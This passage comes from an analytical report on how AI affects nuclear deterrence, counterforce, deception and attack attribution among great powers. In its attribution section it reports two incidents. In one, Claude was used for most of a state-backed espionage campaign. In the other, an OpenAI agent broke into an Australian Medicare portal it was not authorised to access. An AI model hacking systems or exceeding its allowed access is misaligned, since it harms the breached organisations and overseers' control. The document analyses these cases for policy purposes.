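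Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. AI could therefore make a country many times richer than a nuclear-armed rival without making it safe to invade that rival. That would change only if AI made possible a first strike that destroyed the rival's whole nuclear force, or a defence that stopped almost all the weapons that survived a first strike.

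A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same moment. Fearon counts thousands of uncertain steps in such a strike. If it depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, all of them would work only 37% of the time. With 99.99% reliability, the figure rises to 90%. A real plan would include backups, which might improve these odds, but the attacker could not find out by how much. To be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in a hundred uses, an engineer needs about 300 successful trials in a row. The attacker can't hold even one realistic trial against a rival's whole force. AI could run simulations, but their accuracy would depend on assumptions about weapons that the rival works hard to hide.

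A near-perfect defence faces similar problems, and the other side can design weapons to get around it. Missiles can change course unpredictably or fly among cheap decoys. If a general chooses an attack route by a private coin toss, no AI can predict the route before the order goes out. An attacker can also smuggle a bomb in by truck or send it by sea. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

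Many of these countermeasures do not require advanced AI. A government can disconnect its command computers from outside networks and authenticate orders with random codes printed on paper. If AI made submarines easy to find anywhere in the oceans, the three powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarines could not follow.

Fearon has no answer to the possibility that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's weapons, though he suspects nuclear deterrence might not be among the five biggest problems in that case. He also argues that no policy makes sense if we assume AI can do anything physics permits. This is reasonable advice for governments, but it doesn't show that AI couldn't do these things.

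### Submarines, mobile missiles and command networks

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. They considered the main parts of a nuclear force separately.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is full of noise, and designers have made modern submarines very quiet. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. AI could help find submarines by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of surface wakes. The defender could jam the sensors or use decoys that play recordings of submarines. An attacker would also need to find every submarine, since a single one may carry as many as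 200 warheads.

Mobile missiles look more vulnerable because satellites already collect more pictures than analysts can examine, and machine learning is well suited to searching them for a known type of truck. But the defender can hang nets over roads, build dummy launchers, or drive the real ones faster and at night. Winter-Levy stresses that a country doesn't need AI as good as its rival's to use these countermeasures.

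An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. The American command system consists of more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker block the order, and also the hardest to assess. Such an attack would probably delay retaliation rather than prevent it. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

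Their confidence depends on how quickly states adapt. If AI improves an attacker's abilities faster than the defender can respond, the defender is in danger until it catches up. Rivals would have years of warning if a government built a large missile defence, but they might not notice if it used a new AI model to analyse intelligence it already had. Fast progress that rivals can't easily observe would unsettle the balance in AI, and could therefore weaken the nuclear balance too.

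### The case that arsenals are becoming easier to destroy

Before today's AI models existed, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argued the opposite in *The New Era of Counterforce*. They contend that technology is making counterforce, the destruction of an enemy's nuclear weapons, easier. Their summary for the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* gives the example of a warhead launched from an American submarine, which had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. One such warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. Two aimed at each silo would have left about two in 2017.

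Lieber and Press admit that mobile weapons remain a major challenge, but they think better sensors are steadily improving the odds of finding them. They also point out that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy thinks this advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible, because the Soviet Union had many other weapons. A smaller nuclear power might not have those other weapons. Lieber and Press expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen, which is compatible with the view of Fearon, who assumes a well-protected force.

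Many academics think that destroying 90% of a rival's weapons achieves little, because the remaining 10% could still kill millions. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI is much more likely to help a country limit damage than completely disarm a rival, so its effect on deterrence depends partly on which view leaders hold.

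Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes have been possible but too expensive. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites to track submarines and launchers, swarms of underwater drones, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his illustration, the defence loses the spending race when an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, but would win if the interceptor's price fell to $100,000.

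But that is a hundredfold fall, and a tenfold one would only make the two prices equal. Pimpale also cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, where research and overheads make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so eliminating these expenses would cut costs by a factor of two or three. He adds, however, that the price of components also includes engineers' time. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Large savings are therefore possible, but a tenfold saving across a whole weapons programme is still a guess.

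The number of interceptors needed is another difficulty. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth when the missile launched. At that rate, 30,000 interceptors could stop fewer than 20 such missiles launched together from one place.

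More worryingly, the essay suggests that several imperfect measures could work together. A strike on the enemy's leaders and command centres might delay retaliation for minutes or hours while the attacker hunted for surviving launchers, leaving fewer missiles for its defences to stop. If a strike destroyed 95% of 300 missiles and a defence caught 90% of the other 15, one or two would get through. The essay still concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. It argues that states with little AI are in a worse position, because nuclear weapons would only give them time, and they could do little with it. Fearon would reply that these states could still use nets, decoys and lakes.

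None of these calculations includes a third power, which could make even a successful first strike a strategic disaster for the attacker. If China had 300 loaded silos, aiming two warheads at each would use 600, more than a third of what New START allowed the United States to deploy. The United States would then face an undamaged Russian arsenal with a depleted one of its own.

### When all the weapons share a flaw

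Better sensors and cheaper interceptors would help an attacker deal with weapons one at a time. A flaw that all the weapons share could disable the whole force, however many there were, because their chances of survival would no longer be independent. Suppose that an attacker destroys each of *n* weapons with probability *p*, and that there is also a probability *f* that it has found a single flaw that disables them all. The chance that none survives is

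*f* + (1 − *f*)*p*ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.02, the chance is about 14% for 20 weapons and 2% for 200. Another thousand weapons would not lower it further, because the remaining 2% comes entirely from the shared flaw.

The leading AI models are increasingly good at finding unknown weaknesses in software. A shared weakness might be in the system that transmits launch orders, or in a component that every missile gets from the same supplier. It might also be in human behavior. If the drivers of mobile launchers follow habits that an AI model can learn, the model could locate many launchers at once.

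Smaller failures have already happened. In October 2010 a fault at a base in Wyoming interrupted normal contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for about 45 minutes. These were a ninth of America's land-based missiles, and the fault did not affect its submarines.

Having several kinds of nuclear forces protects against shared flaws better than having more weapons of one kind. If submarines, land-based missiles and bombers each had an independent 2% chance of containing a fatal flaw, the chance of all three failing together would be eight in a million. The real risk is higher because all three take orders from the same leaders, partly through the same networks. Britain has only submarines, so it lacks this protection. Disconnecting computers from the internet helps, but the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian centrifuges that were not connected to the internet.

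An attacker would still have trouble relying on such a flaw. It would need to stay inside the rival's systems undetected, and it could not test its malware on them without risking a nuclear alert. The defender might also repair the flaw without knowing that anyone had found it.

Governments that use the same AI model for warning, communications and targeting could introduce new flaws shared by all three systems. *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, in The News, describes AI's current role in nuclear command as limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring.

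### AI can also help to hide weapons

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, gives two reasons to doubt that AI will favour the attacker. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), as Fearon summarises it, he argues that combining readings from many sensors to find a whole nuclear force may be beyond any computer, because the calculation grows too quickly and too much information is missing. Winter-Levy stops short of this claim. Geist's second reason is that AI can also improve deception.

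Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and 950 decoys. An attacker that can't tell them apart has to hit all 1,000 targets. If AI classifies both launchers and decoys correctly 95% of the time, it will identify about 95 objects as launchers, and roughly half of those will be real. The attacker then needs less than a tenth as many warheads, but two or three launchers will still survive because the AI misclassified them as decoys.

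An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes how AI might make deception more convincing. Underwater drones could imitate a particular submarine and adjust their sound as conditions changed. A defender could insert false images into the attacker's satellite data. Russia and Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys that copy the appearance, heat and radar signature of real equipment.

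Deception is dangerous because false data in a rival's early-warning system might show an attack that wasn't happening. The Modern War Institute essay also warns that a flood of corrupted data could make an advanced AI system behave in ways its owner didn't intend. It quotes Geist as saying that the consequences of a world dominated by deception are "far from obvious". Uncertainty might discourage a first strike, but it could also lead to more weapons and more aggressive spying.

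### Safe weapons and frightened leaders

Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even false expectations about AI could lead to an attack. The most dangerous mistake would be for an attacker to believe it could disarm its rival. A defender's mistaken belief that its own weapons are vulnerable can also be dangerous.

Poseidon is a small example of the defender's mistake. Russia seems to have spent years developing it to get around American missile defences that could never have stopped a large Russian attack. Pimpale expects similar reactions to AI well before anyone can carry out the strikes he describes. Governments might build more weapons, threaten one another's satellites, or plan to launch as soon as their sensors indicated an attack.

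Some precautions against a first strike make accidents more likely. For example, driving mobile launchers faster leads to more crashes. Letting junior officers launch without orders allows a country to retaliate if its leaders are killed, but it increases the risk of an unauthorised launch. Roughly 2,100 to 2,200 warheads, mostly American and Russian, are already on high alert, so there could be little time to check whether a warning is mistaken.

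Fearon thinks that a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI makes success more likely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. More secure weapons reduce that fear only if their owners believe they are secure. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats technological progress and beliefs about that progress as separate influences on the risks governments take when adding AI to nuclear systems. Unjustified fear is hard to remove because a government would have to reveal how it searches for its rival's submarines to prove that it can't find them.

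### Pressure that falls short of invasion

Nuclear weapons are best at deterring attacks that threaten a country's survival. Fearon accepts that better AI might help a state take marginal territory even from a nuclear power. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a more gradual strategy, in which the leading AI power makes a series of limited demands and uses deniable attacks to slow its rival's economy. No single step would justify nuclear war. But the leading power would be taking a large gamble, because nobody can be sure which demand would provoke a nuclear response.

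According to the essay, Russia could be left behind as the United States and China automate their economies. The Soviet Union's roughly 30,000 warheads did not prevent its collapse in 1991, but that collapse had many domestic causes, and foreign pressure on nuclear states has a poor record. Winter-Levy notes that the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have very limited ability to coerce it. Nuclear weapons could therefore preserve a state's independence for a long time, even if it loses influence.

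### AI powers without nuclear weapons

A state such as Japan or South Korea could become an important AI power without having nuclear weapons. For such states, the balance of conventional forces still matters, and so does a rival's lead in AI. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it defeat Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, in a war where neither side had a nuclear deterrent. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders once several states have it, because attackers have to cross open ground under accurate fire. That would help a state with good AI, but perhaps not one that had fallen well behind.

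Japan and South Korea rely on an American promise to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. An enemy may doubt that the United States would risk its own cities to protect theirs. AI could make the promise more credible if it helped the United States limit the damage from retaliation, but that ability would also alarm China and Russia.

In Europe, France is offering a partial alternative. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which draws on the Russian broadcaster RT, reports that President Emmanuel Macron has proposed basing French nuclear weapons in other European countries. He also plans to enlarge the French arsenal, now about 290 warheads, and to stop publishing its size. Moscow wants any future agreement with Washington to account for British and French forces, so using French weapons to protect allies could make arms control harder.

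Relying on an ally also limits a state's freedom to change sides. In 1959 Moscow withdrew its promise to give China a sample atomic bomb, and China built its own. China could then quarrel openly with the Soviet Union without finding another protector. A non-nuclear AI power might have the best models in its region and still need a new protector before it could break with its ally.

A state without nuclear weapons might also threaten a neighbour's nuclear forces. South Korea already plans to use conventional missiles against North Korea's, and better AI could help it find its targets. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Better South Korean intelligence could therefore make a crisis more dangerous for South Korea.

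A non-nuclear AI power could try to build its own bomb. Japan and South Korea have the technical skills, but they probably could not finish before the work was discovered. Until they had weapons that could survive an attack, they would be exposed to the kind of preventive strike that the United States considered against China before 1964.

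## Could an attack be traced to a state?

A threat of retaliation works only if the victim can tell whom to hit. This requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and who is responsible for it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) opens with a 2010 remark by William Lynn, then the American deputy defence secretary, that "a missile comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally doesn't. Attributing a missile attack would seldom have been difficult during the triangle years.

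### How a missile identified its owner

From the early 1970s, American satellites could detect the heat of a rocket engine within about a minute of launch. Radars picked up the missile later, and analysts could trace its path back to a launch site, usually a silo they had already photographed. Few states owned long-range missiles, and they guarded them closely, so anyone who knew where a missile had come from also knew which government was responsible.

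Tracing an attack mattered more with three powers than with two. If the United States and the Soviet Union had been the only nuclear powers, an unexplained nuclear explosion in either country would have had one obvious suspect. Once China had the bomb, there were two suspects. A victim that guessed wrong would have gone to war with an innocent country, and the real attacker would have watched its two rivals fight each other.

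Cold War warning systems sometimes gave false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet launch because a training scenario had got into the live system. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported sunlight on high clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would be bigger. In both cases the officers had to decide whether an attack was happening, but they did not have to work out who was responsible.

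Even a correctly identified launch could be misread, because its target was not immediately clear. American land-based missiles aimed at China would have crossed Soviet territory, and Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to work out the target.

On 22 September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear test, over the ocean far south of Africa. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a bomb. Many intelligence analysts disagreed and suspected Israel or South Africa, but no government has admitted to a test. The flash harmed nobody, so no government had to decide whom to punish.

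### Catalytic war

Strategists also worried that someone might cause such confusion on purpose. Herman Kahn, then at RAND, wrote in 1960 about "catalytic war", a war between two powers that a third party deliberately provokes. By the end of the decade China was an obvious candidate for that role, since it was the weakest of the three powers and had quarrelled with both others.

During the SALT talks in 1970, Soviet negotiators suggested that the superpowers agree to act together against any third nuclear power that tried to provoke a war between them. Nixon's government was trying to improve relations with China and refused, because the proposal was plainly aimed at Beijing. In September 1971, the two sides settled for a narrower agreement, in which each promised to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and about unidentified objects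 detected by its warning systems.

As far as anyone knows, no state ever attempted a catalytic nuclear attack. It would have been hard to carry out, because the provoker would have needed both a nuclear weapon and a way to make it seem to come from somewhere else. China's missiles were based on its own soil, and it had no missile submarine in service until the 1980s.

A cyberattack requires much less equipment, because the attacker can work through computers in another country. Baliga and colleagues cite American officials who say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea.

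A near miss occurred in 1998, when intruders took data from American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. The intrusions came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### Machine, operator and state

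Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford University, separates three questions that people often treat as one: which machine acted, who operated it, and which party, usually a state, is ultimately responsible. Identifying the machine answers the other two questions when a missile comes from a known silo, but it did not in three well-known computer attacks.

| Attack | Machine | Operator | Responsible state |
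|---|---|---|---|
| Missile from a silo | Located within minutes | The owner's armed forces | The owner |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | A worm that researchers took apart | Never officially named | The United States and Israel, by most accounts |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's Claude model | A group that Anthropic tracked | China, according to Anthropic |
| Australian portal, 2026 | An OpenAI agent | OpenAI | None |

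The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, for more than a year before anyone identified it. Baliga and colleagues report that the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. European security researchers found the worm because it had spread to computers worldwide. It did damage only in conditions that matched Natanz, which was good evidence of the target but didn't show who had written it. The case against the United States and Israel rests on their motive, the skill the work required, and press reports from 2012 that cited unnamed officials. Neither government has formally acknowledged involvement.

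The second case is the first large espionage campaign that a company has described as run mostly by AI. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic reported that in mid-September it had detected hackers using its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies. It said the hackers had got into a small number of them, and estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

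Anthropic could answer the first question with authority because it owned the model and could see the requests from the hackers' accounts. It said it was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but it did not publish its evidence, and several security researchers complained that they could not check the claim. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he did not know the details and that China opposed hacking. Anthropic may well be right, but a third country's government would have had to take an American company's word against Beijing's.

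AI could make the second question harder. Investigators often recognise a group of hackers by its working hours, language mistakes and coding habits, and these clues become scarcer when a commercial model does most of the work. But a company that runs a model can keep records of what each customer asked it to do, and older hacking tools left no such record. An attacker can avoid creating these records by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

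### The Australian portal

The third case involved an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages presented to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files.

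OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and did not mention the breach. On 10 September the company emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message until the next afternoon. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September. OpenAI later said it had spent the month between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

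OpenAI did not deny that its agent was responsible. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the company's statement that "our models took actions we did not intend" and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Marles confirmed that the portal held only aggregated data. The Australian government ordered a rapid review but published the recommendations without the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public account of what the agent did therefore still depends heavily on OpenAI.

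Legal responsibility is less clear. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law, and the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't show that the agent's actions were legal, and Marles had earlier said the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that AI companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such breaches. The government plans to make reporting compulsory.

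Australia learned who had entered its system because the operator, OpenAI, admitted it twelve weeks later. Without that admission, the government might not have known about the intrusion at all. The targets of the 2025 campaign also relied on an AI company for the public account of who had attacked them, and Iran relied on foreign researchers.

Australia is also an American ally, and the files were not very sensitive. If an American company's agent had entered a Chinese military network during a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody had intended it. Each real accident makes it more plausible to claim that an attack was an accident, and so makes the claim more useful to a state that did order one.

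### Why one aggressive suspect helps the others

Baliga and colleagues model deterrence when a defender has several possible attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack at any time. The defender then receives an imperfect signal of whether an attack took place and who carried it out, and decides whether to retaliate. It can make three kinds of mistake:

- A false alarm is a signal of an attack that did not happen, as in 1979 and 1983.
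- A detection failure is an attack that the defender misses, as Iran did with Stuxnet.
- In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong attacker, as American investigators did in 1998.

Each attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it, so it attacks if *x* is greater than the added risk of retaliation. The defender gains *y* from hitting the guilty party but loses 1 − *y* if it hits an innocent one, so it retaliates only when the probability that a suspect is guilty is at least 1 − *y*.

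To estimate that probability, the defender combines the evidence with what it already suspected. If we leave out false alarms, the probability that suspect *i* is guilty is

*w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / (*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ).

Here *w*ᵢ is the probability, before the defender sees the evidence, that suspect *i* was the attacker, and *e*ᵢ is the probability of seeing that evidence if *i* was the attacker. Suppose the suspects are two rival powers, A and B, and an outsider, C.

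| Suspect | Prior suspicion | Probability of the cyber evidence | Chance of guilt | Probability of the missile evidence | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 68% | 0.99 | 99% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 19% | 0.01 | 1% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 13% | 0 | 0% |

In the cyber case, the probability that A did it is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.09 + 0.06) = 0.68. The evidence is several times likelier if A did it than if either of the others did, yet a defender that retaliated against A would still be wrong almost a third of the time. In one of the paper's examples, the defender must be 75% sure before it retaliates, so here it would do nothing. With evidence as clear as a missile launch provides, the defender's prior suspicions would hardly matter.

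Suppose B attacks and the evidence points to B. Evidence like this would appear with probability 0.8 if B did it, 0.3 if A did and 0.2 if C did. B is then 57% likely to be guilty. If A becomes twice as aggressive while B and C behave as before, the same evidence leaves B only 44% likely to be guilty. A defender that retaliates when a suspect is more likely guilty than not would strike B in the first case but not the second.

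A's change in behaviour therefore makes it safer for both B and C to attack. If the evidence against B were as strong as the evidence a missile leaves, the probability that B was responsible would fall only from 99% to 97%, and B would gain almost nothing. Traceable weapons thus let each pair of powers deter each other largely regardless of how anyone else behaves.

The effect is limited. Suspicion depends on how aggressive each suspect is compared with the others, so B and C attract more of it as they attack more, and the model settles at a single equilibrium. Still, it means a defender can't treat its adversaries one at a time. In a magazine article, *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, the same three economists argue that an American focus on China and Russia alone tempts others to be more aggressive. Their attacks would give China and Russia more cover.

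Better intelligence can also weaken deterrence. In another of the paper's examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. It misses a third of Israeli attacks, but one of its signals appears only when Saudi Arabia attacks, and Iran retaliates whenever it sees that signal. Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks. Iran is no longer sure enough to punish Saudi Arabia, which then attacks at every opportunity. The extra Saudi attacks also weaken the evidence against Israel, so Iran retaliates against neither.

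AI could make misidentification more common. Wildeford and Delaney expect that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and they ask whom a victim would punish after an attack by an autonomous swarm with no clear operator. If B imitated A well enough to raise B's probability of leaving the cyber evidence in the table of suspects from 0.3 to 0.7, A's chance of guilt would fall from 68% to 54%. A second, independent clue as good as the first would normally raise A's chance of guilt from 68% to 87%, but an AI system that can forge one clue might forge the other to match.

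The model probably understates the danger in a triangle, because it assumes that no attacker cares what happens to another. B might welcome a mistaken strike on A by the defender. In the model, B attacks when its gain from attacking, *x*, exceeds the added risk of retaliation, *r*. Suppose B also gains *g* when the defender wrongly hits A, and attacking raises the chance of this by *m*. B then attacks when *x* > *r* − *mg*, where *mg* is the catalytic motive. With *r* = 0.5, *m* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, the gain needed to justify an attack falls from 0.50 to 0.35.

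### Context and proof

A large attack would probably happen during a dispute, when governments would have a good idea of who wanted what. If the victim already thought A was 90% likely to be behind any attack, and B and C 5% each, the cyber evidence in the table would raise its estimate for A to 97%. An attacker that wants to force a concession also has to let the victim know who is demanding it.

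But a state trying to provoke a catalytic war would choose such a moment. Suppose the victim suspects A as strongly as before, but B attacks and leaves the evidence that pointed to B in the earlier example. The victim would still think A was 84% likely to be guilty. Political context helps the victim identify the attacker when it is the obvious suspect, but it also makes the victim more likely to blame that suspect for someone else's attack.

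Governments also act on less proof than a court would require. In April 1986, a bomb killed American soldiers in a West Berlin nightclub. Ten days later, the United States bombed Libya on the evidence of intercepted Libyan messages. A German court did not convict the bombers until 2001. Many American officials believed that Iran attacked the websites of American banks in 2012 partly in retaliation for Stuxnet, even though Washington had not admitted responsibility for it.

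So an attacker cannot count on safety just because nobody can prove its guilt. But Libya could do little to the United States in return, and the attacks on the banks did limited damage. A government considering a serious attack on a nuclear power would want to be much surer who was responsible, since a mistake could lead to the destruction of several of its own cities. The United States has sometimes declined to act even against intrusions it took seriously. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* says that it did not retaliate for Titan Rain, a series of thefts from American military networks in the early 2000s, because it was uncertain about the culprit.

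Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can commit to a retaliation policy in advance, but that the best policy may be to retaliate less when an attack's origin is especially doubtful. They would aim any tougher threats at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, which aren't necessarily the most aggressive.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that mutual assured AI malfunction avoids the attribution problem, since a state may give up a dangerous project because it expects sabotage from somebody. That is reasonable, but they also want states to use escalating sabotage to communicate how worried they are and how far they are prepared to go. Anonymous sabotage communicates this poorly because the victim does not know whose worries to address or whom to negotiate with. Their reply also leaves out what would deter the saboteurs.

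### Deterring covert attacks

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways the United States or China could discourage preventive attacks on its AI development. Either country could make an attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish it, or reassure its rival enough that the rival prefers not to attack.

Threatening to punish attackers is attractive because it can cost less than defending every target. The United States already pays for armed forces designed to fight China, whereas guarding every laboratory, power line and chip factory would cost a great deal. But a state has little reason to fear retaliation if it expects its role in an attack to stay hidden. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American data centres anonymously, because American sensors would detect the attack and very few countries could carry one out. A cyberattack, sabotage or the bribery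 of an employee might be harder to trace.

He adds that an attack small enough to hide may also achieve less. This is a fair point about a single attack, but a corrupted training run might set a developer back months without anyone knowing there had been an attack.

The Iranian example shows that better attribution isn't always a good thing, although Mueller considers it "unequivocally desirable". Detecting more attacks helps deterrence only if the victim can also tell who carried them out. Improvements that reduce false alarms are safer, as are those that detect attacks whose perpetrators can be identified.

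Reassurance and protection can both work without attribution. Reassurance requires a rival to believe the promises. Backup facilities and better-defended targets make sabotage less rewarding for every possible attacker, including one that nobody suspects. But the defender must pay for them in advance, and much of the cost would fall on private companies that may not think the danger justifies it. An attacker can target any weak point they leave unprotected.

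## Which states and companies would count as powers?

By 1974 seven countries had probably built nuclear weapons or tested a device, but only three belonged to the strategic triangle. The other four were Britain, which tested its first weapon in 1952, France, which followed in 1960, India, which exploded a device in 1974, and Israel, which had probably built its first weapons by 1967 but has never confirmed this. The triangle kept the same members for about two decades. In AI, a newcomer can join the leaders within three years or copy someone else's model in a day, and it can lose its place almost as fast.

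### Why the triangle had no fourth corner

Under Dittmer's preconditions, a country with nuclear weapons counted as a corner of the strategic triangle only if the other players saw it as important in its own right. Britain did not qualify because it depended on the United States. It bought American Polaris missiles under a 1962 agreement, and in the SALT talks Soviet negotiators treated British and French submarines as additions to the American force. France had a better claim, since it had built its own weapons and had left NATO's military command in 1966. But it stayed in the alliance, and neither superpower expected it to change sides.

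India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974, then waited 24 years before testing again and declaring itself a nuclear-armed state. Israel kept its arsenal secret and was mainly concerned with enemies in its own region. Even China was not seen by Washington as a possible partner against Moscow until about five years after its first nuclear test.

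Becoming a power also took a long time. China decided to build a bomb in 1955 and needed nine years to test one, and its long-range missiles took much longer. From 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed most other states not to build nuclear weapons. The three powers therefore had years of warning before anyone could join them. They also did not have to keep improving their weapons to keep their position, since a bomb built in 1964 could still destroy a city in 1984.

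### Ways into the first rank, and out of it

An AI developer can rise much faster. Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023. By December 2025 it was using the equivalent of about 615,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in the two years to that date. Both companies had easy access to American capital and American-designed chips, which a foreign government might not have. Leicht's figure of $500 billion for a joint project of the middle powers is a rough guide to what building from scratch would cost them.

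The other routes are cheaper, but each leaves the newcomer dependent on somebody.

| Route | What the newcomer gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Building compute | The ability to train its own models | A secure supply of chips, unless it makes them |
| Copying published weights | A working model within a day | The leaders' newest capabilities |
| Stealing weights | A frontier model | The next version, and perhaps the software around the model |
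| Training on a rival's outputs | Faster progress for less money | A way to overtake the rival |
| Receiving a model from an ally | Frontier performance | Control over whether it keeps the model |

Theft has a nuclear precedent. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make the plutonium, whereas a thief who copies model weights needs only enough chips to run them. Although the United States leads in AI, CNAS recommends that it prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI technology if China builds it first.

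Theft may not add many new powers, though. In its discussion of sabotage, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a regime in which AI projects are secure enough to keep out non-state groups but not rival governments. At that level of security, theft would mostly help states that already had first-rate intelligence services. A stolen model also loses value quickly. If capability, measured by task length as before, doubles every four months, a stolen frontier model has an eighth of the frontier's capability a year after the theft.

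Distillation means sending huge numbers of questions to a rival's leading model and training another model on the answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories made much of their progress this way, which several of them deny. American companies have started to block distillation. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against it, and developers increasingly hide the step-by-step reasoning that makes a model's answers most useful to anyone copying it.

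Access to an ally's model may be the least secure of all. Britain kept its Polaris missiles in its own submarines, whereas a government that uses an American model over the internet holds no copy of it. In June 2026 a US government order cut off all of Anthropic's customers, including those in allied countries, from its newest models.

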